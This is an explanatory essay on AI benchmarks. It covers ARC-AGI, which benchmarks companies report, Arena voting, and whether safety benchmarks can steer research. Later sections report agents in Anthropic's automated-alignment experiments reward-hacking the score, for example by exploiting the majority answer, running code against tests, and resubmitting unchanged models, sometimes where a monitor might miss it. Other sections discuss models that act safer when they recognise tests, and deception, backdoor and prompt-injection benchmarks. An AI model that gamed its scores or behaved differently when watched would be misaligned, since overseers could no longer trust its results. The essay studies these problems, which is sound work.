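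His test, now called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, such as every closed shape turning yellow inside. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should help very little.

In 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop started the ARC Prize, which offered more than $1 million for programs that could solve hidden puzzles on limited computing power. Winners had to publish their code. The founders thought enthusiasm for ever larger language models had crowded out new ideas, so they tried to use a benchmark to broaden research, which critics say benchmarks narrow.

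The best score in that year's contest rose from 33% to 55.5%. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power, outside the contest and its limits. The organisers responded with harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 has harder grid puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 puts the solver into small interactive environments without instructions.

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
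|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best models at launch | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, set-up adapted to OpenAI's models | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The first score comes from Chollet and colleagues' paper *ARC-AGI-2*. The March 2026 figure comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which reported that people could solve all of the environments. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the foundation's November results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In a separate article, he reports a score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard set-up. So Anthropic's model leads under one set of rules, and OpenAI has a perfect score under another.

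ARC-AGI seems to have worked better as a measure of progress than as a way to steer it. There is some evidence that it influenced companies, since OpenAI announced its results prominently and somebody adapted a set-up to its models. But ARC-AGI isn't among the 15 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found most often in the announcements of 2025, where mathematics and general knowledge dominate. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro also rose sharply within eight months, which suggests that models were improving at many things at once. And the highest scores on ARC-AGI came from large general models, not from the small, cheap and unconventional programs that the prize was for. Only companies' internal records could show how much of their training they aimed at such puzzles, and those aren't public.

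### What companies choose to report

Baack and colleagues read the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025, and listed every benchmark mentioned. The developers included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, four Chinese companies and a few research organisations. Of the 231 benchmarks they mentioned, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in just one release. The most popular, the 2025 edition of an American school mathematics competition called AIME, was in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most popular was in 24.5%. Anyone comparing two models from their announcements may therefore find few benchmarks in common.

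Developers also describe the same test differently. LiveCodeBench measures programming, but only 53.7% of the releases that mentioned it described it as a programming test. xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Criticism seems to do little to stop developers from mentioning a benchmark. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. More than 60% of that benchmark's mentions in 2025 came after the report.

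Companies increasingly write the tests as well. Across the 231 benchmarks, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% in universities. For benchmarks from 2025 alone, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%. Developers made or helped make 36 of the benchmarks and then scored their own models on them. OpenAI accounted for ten of these.

These figures show what companies advertise more than what they test. Baack and colleagues left out the longer technical documents that many developers publish, and companies run many tests they never mention. The yearly figures also contain at least one mistake, because the study treats SWE-bench Verified as a 2025 benchmark. But most customers and journalists read the announcements rather than the technical documents, so the choice of benchmarks matters even if engineers use others.

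### Many tests, few places

Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, seem to find the opposite of fragmentation. They studied a public registry of language model benchmarks and found that the United States, China and the United Kingdom produced 83% of them. They also scored each benchmark's influence:

influence = ln(1 + citations) + 0.25 × ln(1 + GitHub stars)

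A benchmark with 1,000 citations and 500 stars (bookmarks on the code-sharing site) scores 6.9 for its citations and 1.6 for its stars, a total of 8.5. One with ten citations and no stars scores 2.4. The institutions whose researchers worked on a benchmark split its score equally. By this measure, the top institution held 31% of all influence and the top three held nearly half.

The institutional figures may be unreliable. Cebrian and colleagues report a value of 0.042 for a standard index of concentration, the sum of the squared shares. But a single share of 31% would add 0.31², or 0.096, so the two numbers can't both be right. The researchers also had a language model guess where each author worked, using little more than the author's name and the paper's title and year. The 83% figure relies on the same guesses, but the model is less likely to get a country wrong than a university.

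The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Baack and colleagues count how many developers report each test, while Cebrian and colleagues look at where the tests come from and who cites them. Suppose ten companies each report five tests of their own, and all ten also report the same three shared tests. Of these 53 tests, 94% appear in only one company's announcements. If all ten companies are in two countries and researchers mostly cite the three shared tests, origins and influence are concentrated even though few tests are in common use.

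Citations build up over years, so they favour older tests, whereas 71.9% of the benchmarks that developers reported in 2025 were less than about three years old. Companies can choose from a great many tests, but most come from the same few countries as the companies themselves. Earlier datasets had similarly narrow origins, and those from a dozen institutions accounted for half of dataset use.

### Votes instead of questions

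Chatbot Arena, which its operators renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, simply Arena, has no fixed questions to leak. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In the usual version of such a system, a model rated *d* points above another should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

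so a lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of the time.

The visitors write the questions, and they aren't typical of everyone who uses AI. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. About 30% of the requests concerned programming and AI. More than 1,000 were greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner 79% of the time. The models' order also varied by topic, so a writer and a programmer might need different rankings.

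Another complaint is that some companies get more access than others. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result, and that Meta had tested 27 before Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's contests, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received under a third. Companies can use that data to learn what voters like and train models to please them. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

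The organisers replied that the paper contained errors. They said that every developer was welcome to submit models for testing, and that a company that submits fewer isn't being treated unfairly.

How much private testing helps depends on whether the site rates the released model on fresh votes. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and luck typically moves each one's rating by 10 points. The top-rated one will appear about 20 points better than it is, but fresh votes will remove that advantage. If the versions really differ, the company has found the one that voters prefer, and fresh votes will confirm it. The organisers can fairly call that an improvement, but it is an improvement at winning votes, and a company that can test 27 versions has a better chance of achieving it than one that can test two.

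### Rule-setting as power

*The Benchmark Trap*, by the philosopher Jason Branford and Angelie Kraft, treats all this as a question of power. It argues that a benchmark turns a limited performance into a public claim about what a system is, such as that it can reason or is safe. Journalists repeat the claim, buyers act on it, and regulators may rely on it when they decide what can go on sale. Whoever writes the test or decides which result to publicise can therefore influence news coverage, purchases and regulation as well as rankings.

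Branford and Kraft's strongest example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from professional mathematicians. OpenAI paid for it and cited o3's score on it when announcing the model in December 2024. The two organisations had agreed to keep the funding secret until then, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Outsiders therefore judged the score without knowing that the company being tested had paid for the test, though this doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. Branford and Kraft also quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that Meta's Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that Meta used different versions of the model for different benchmarks.

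The paper's charge of injustice draws on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who held that ordinary practices can be oppressive even if nobody means any harm. A laboratory that reports the usual benchmarks does nothing wrong, but if all laboratories do so, the ones that can't afford to compete lose recognition and influence. This argument describes the harm to small laboratories fairly well, but it is less convincing about who sets the benchmarks, because a team at Princeton and a critic of the industry's methods both produced tests that the largest companies felt they had to take. Companies had more control afterward, including over which tasks counted as fair and when a test was finished.

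Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes limiting this control with the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Organisers would publish the results of their checks and of a search for leaked answers, any requirements hidden in the tests, and a second score on the tasks that passed the checks. Audits are expensive. OpenAI's first one took about 5,100 reviews, which few universities could pay for. AI agents are making audits cheaper, however. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents and a researcher who checked their findings marked 200 tasks as broken, while a separate review with five engineers on each task marked 249.

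## Can a benchmark direct research on AI safety?

AI safety research aims to stop AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their makers didn't intend. Companies compete on coding tests because customers pay for coding, but safety earns money less directly. Some researchers have therefore tried to write benchmarks that would draw people to safety, much as François Chollet did with ARC-AGI for general reasoning. But many unintended behaviours, such as deceiving a user, are harder to score than a bug fix.

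### The case for safety benchmarks

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit directed by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, wrote that "Metrics drive the ML field." If that is true, somebody has to find measures that improve as AI gets safer and turn them into benchmarks.

The worry that a chatbot might help someone commit a crime is too vague to let two laboratories compare results. HarmBench, a test from 2024, turns that worry into 410 requests for help with things that break laws or social norms. One group can look for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, another can train the model to resist them, and both can report the share of attacks that fail.

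*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) says that benchmarks set up an implicit competition and provide information about what models can do, which can guide policy. Both functions affect where researchers and funders put their effort.

### SafeBench

In March 2024 the Center for AI Safety opened SafeBench, a contest for new safety benchmarks that took entries until February 2025. The center's rules excluded benchmarks that were already public when the contest opened. The contest drew nearly 100 entries. Judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy it was to score. The center published the results in its newsletter issue *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*.

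| Winner | Prize | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Whether a model can solve 40 professional-level hacking exercises |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether an agent resists instructions that an attacker has hidden in its data |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | How well attackers can plant hidden triggers in a model |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Whether an agent can exploit 40 critical flaws in real web applications |
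| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether jailbreaks written for text models also work on models that read images |
| Poser | $20,000 | Whether a tester can spot a deceptive model from its internal workings |
| SAD | $20,000 | What a model knows about itself and its situation |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Whether a model can find and correct errors in laboratory protocols |

The center reported that the American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic had already used one winner, Cybench, to evaluate leading models. That shows demand for the test as a measuring tool, but it isn't evidence that anyone changed what they worked on.

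Four of the eight benchmarks (Cybench, CVE-Bench, SAD and BioLP-bench) measure abilities that could be dangerous, so a higher score is a warning. If a task community formed around one of them and raised the score in the usual way, it would make models more dangerous. Ren and colleagues describe a way around this in WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and computer attacks. They treat fewer correct answers as a better result, so researchers can compete to remove the knowledge.

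### Safety scores that follow capability

If a benchmark is to direct people to safety work, its score should rise because of safety work. Ren and colleagues tested whether it rises anyway as models get better at everything. Their method has three steps:

1. They scored 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as school mathematics and common sense, and put all the tests on the same scale.
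2. They used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted sum of the tests that best spreads the models apart. This sum, which captured about 71% of the variation among the models, became each model's capability score.
3. For each safety benchmark, they compared the order of the models on safety with their order on capability.

The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are n models, then

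ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5 on a safety test. Two models differ by one place between the rankings, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. If the safety ranks are instead 4, 5, 3, 1 and 2, the sum is 36 and ρ is −80%, so the more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

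| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (a test bed for research on overseeing strong AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
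| GCG attack on HarmBench | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the 12 capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked general capability at least as closely as the capability tests tracked each other. Ren and colleagues classify correlations below 40% as low, and they found that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability.

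When scores on a safety benchmark rise with general capability, a laboratory can top the leaderboard by training a larger model, which it was probably going to do anyway. The benchmark then adds no new incentive, and it may send safety researchers to problems that bigger models will solve without them. It also lets a company present a more powerful model as a safer one, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They say that Google DeepMind reported BBQ Disambiguated, one part of a bias test, as a safety result, although its correlation with capability was 76.8% and the test's creators had included it only for comparison.

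Sometimes the formula alone makes the difference. Suppose model A claims 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time, while model B claims 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both judge their own reliability perfectly, so a measure of calibration error gives each of them a perfect zero. The Brier score, another common measure, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, counting 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

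A: 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

B: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

A model can get a lower (better) Brier score by answering more questions correctly, even if its confidence is no better calibrated. Across the language models tested, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error had a 20.1% correlation.

### How far the correlations can guide research

The high correlations are more certain than the low ones. With only 26 models, the usual approximation puts the true value between about 60% and 90% when the measured correlation is 81%. When the measured correlation is 33%, the true value could be anywhere from zero to more than 60%. The models also dated from 2024 or earlier, and newer training could have changed how jailbreak resistance, for example, varies with capability.

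Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either. A test that gave models random scores would have a correlation near zero and measure nothing, so a benchmark still needs separate evidence that it measures what it is meant to measure.

A safety property can also be important even if it correlates highly with general capability. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect, however its makers achieved it. The advice to work on something else assumes that scaling will eliminate the remaining errors, but a trend across mostly weak models can't guarantee that for the last few per cent.

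Comparing the same model before and after a safety method is a simple way to keep capability from inflating the result, unless the method itself raises capability. Ren and colleagues doubt that such rules last. Early work on whether image classifiers cope with blurred or noisy pictures controlled for general accuracy, but later papers gradually stopped doing so. Ren and colleagues would prefer benchmarks designed to remove capability from the score, and they want every new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability.

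### Failures that resist scoring

Unlike a speech recogniser, a language model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, and it may then behave better than it would in use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations of some kind, but recognises 80% of the test scenarios as tests and behaves well in all of those. It will misbehave in 2% of the test scenarios. If further training teaches it to recognise 95% of them, the measured rate will fall to 0.5% with no change in real use.

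METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to a summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR found the risk low but worried that the model's awareness of evaluations might weaken the evidence and that testers might have missed some misbehaviour.

Researchers can try to guard against training methods that only make a model look safe on a benchmark. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, rejected methods that made large models more aware of being tested or made them refuse harmless requests, since either can make a model look safe. But the check for test awareness works only if testers can detect that awareness.

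Tests can miss failures simply because they are rare. If a model fails once in 100,000 conversations, a test with 1,000 conversations has a 99% chance of finding nothing. A service with ten million conversations a day would still have about 100 failures daily. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each measurement slow and expensive. They also note that new kinds of failure have no benchmark.

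The Poser benchmark consists of 324 pairs of models, each with one consistently aligned model and one trained to be deceptive. Researchers try to identify the deceptive model by examining the models' internal workings instead of their answers, and can then check whether they were right. This turns the vague problem of detecting deception into a scored task. But because the deception was deliberately trained into the models, a method that detects it might miss deception that arises on its own.

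### Progress where success is easy to check

AI systems now do part of the research, so the difference between scored and unscored problems matters more. From August to October 2026, a METR team worked inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

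According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence came mostly from an index that combines many benchmark scores, on which progress was 1.9 times as fast, or 1.4 times with other companies' models included. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

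The estimate is itself a benchmark result, so it covers only what benchmarks measure. Lorica (2026) observes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the estimate applies to more complex work. Another METR study, published two weeks later, gives some idea. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated findings on how long a task AI models can complete and added more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

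Reinforcement learning probably explains the difference, because a computer can check a proof or a program far more easily than a choice of research direction. Safety problems with a good measure of progress can therefore benefit from the acceleration, while those without one may fall behind.

### Agents that raise a safety score

Two Anthropic experiments in 2026 gave AI agents a safety score to raise. The first, in April, concerned a stand-in for a future problem, how people can supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had a small language model label training examples, with many mistakes, for a larger model. The aim was to get the larger model to do well in spite of its teacher's mistakes. The measure was the performance gap recovered:

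PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60%, a student trained on correct labels gets 80% and a student trained on the teacher's labels gets 75%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents invented their own methods, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a forum.

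The methods did less well elsewhere. The best one, developed on data about which chat answers people prefer, scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on code, and the second-best made results on code worse. The researchers tested only one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system. It gained half a point, which could be chance, though they suspected that their own set-up partly explained the small gain. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) concludes that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

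Some agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. On the code task, which was to judge whether a program was correct, an agent ran the program against tests. Anthropic disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, agents rationed their attempts and used the same tricks.

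In the second experiment, published in August, Chen and colleagues set agents on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. They built in protections that the April study had lacked:

- Each failure had three to five benchmarks from different sources. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw their questions.
- The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. The total was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closes 60%, 60% and 0% therefore gets 0, whereas the ordinary average would give it 40%.
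- The agents didn't know about another benchmark for the same failure, which the researchers used as a check.
- A method failed if it clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The best methods improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and most of the gains also appeared in open-ended conversations with an auditing program and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The target model was fixed and its general abilities were largely unchanged, so greater capability can't explain these gains as it can explain Ren's correlations. Much room for improvement remained, since in two runs on sycophancy, for instance, agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

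When the agents worked on a single benchmark, their methods didn't carry over to other tests. This is good evidence that one safety benchmark would guide automated research poorly, and that several different tests of the same failure can guide it much better.

The agents also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed any, typically within about six hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

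### What the scores missed

Chen and colleagues flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a lucky score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the cheating methods became a reported result. But the monitor was itself a Claude model, and *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that current research agents aren't good enough at finding such hacks, so the true rate could be higher. Agents that tried harder to hide their cheating would also be harder to catch.

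The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements would last through heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, which companies now use widely. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The scores are close, but only on the ten failures that both the training and the audit covered.

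An overall judgement of safety also has to cover what benchmarks don't measure. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), developers will want to estimate how likely the next model is to be scheming, or secretly working against them. The paper argues that mistakes in AI-run research will be harder to find than people's mistakes, so this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent sabotages the work. Well-measured improvements could make the error worse if they lead developers to overlook a failure that nobody has measured.

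### Choosing the problems

Spelda and Stritecky (2026) argue in *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science* that benchmarks influence the direction of science as a whole. Scientists contribute problems to public tests, developers improve their models on those tests, and scientists then use the models for research. Scientists who contribute a problem are therefore asking for help with that kind of problem, and models will speed up the areas that contribute the most. Spelda and Stritecky want reviewers to ask where a new benchmark will steer research as well as whether it is valid. They propose keeping benchmarks varied by favouring those on which models' scores are hard to predict from existing tests.

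Ren and colleagues reached almost the same rule by considering safety scores that follow capability, since existing tests already predict those scores. Both rules could favor a benchmark with random scores, which are also hard to predict. Spelda and Stritecky largely avoid this problem by requiring a benchmark to be valid.

Their argument is philosophical, but there is related evidence on how scientists use AI. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, had a language model identify papers that used AI. According to sciencenews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, AI users cluster in fields that already have large, structured datasets, which may crowd out new fields that lack them. James Evans, one of the researchers, thinks funders could change this by paying for data collection in other fields. Scientists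 who take up AI may differ from those who don't in other ways, so the pattern doesn't show how much AI itself narrows research.

The April experiment showed a similar narrowing among agents. When all nine started with the same instructions, they soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress than when each had its own vague starting point. In August, different starting ideas from human researchers made no difference, perhaps because those agents had all first read a broad survey of earlier methods. They still converged, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own better answers.

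Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having ideas to designing evaluations. People still seem to be needed for evaluation design. *Aligning Autoresearch* studied how people and agents create benchmarks together and found that people remain pivotal, especially in coming up with the idea. This agrees with METR's finding about AI-designed evaluations.

AI agents that can do research change what a contest like SafeBench could achieve. In 2024 a new safety benchmark could steer research only if enough people chose to work on it. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while they paid their human researchers $150 an hour, so a funder with a good test can now also pay for agents to work on it. A bad test will also do harm sooner, because the agents will find its shortcuts within days.
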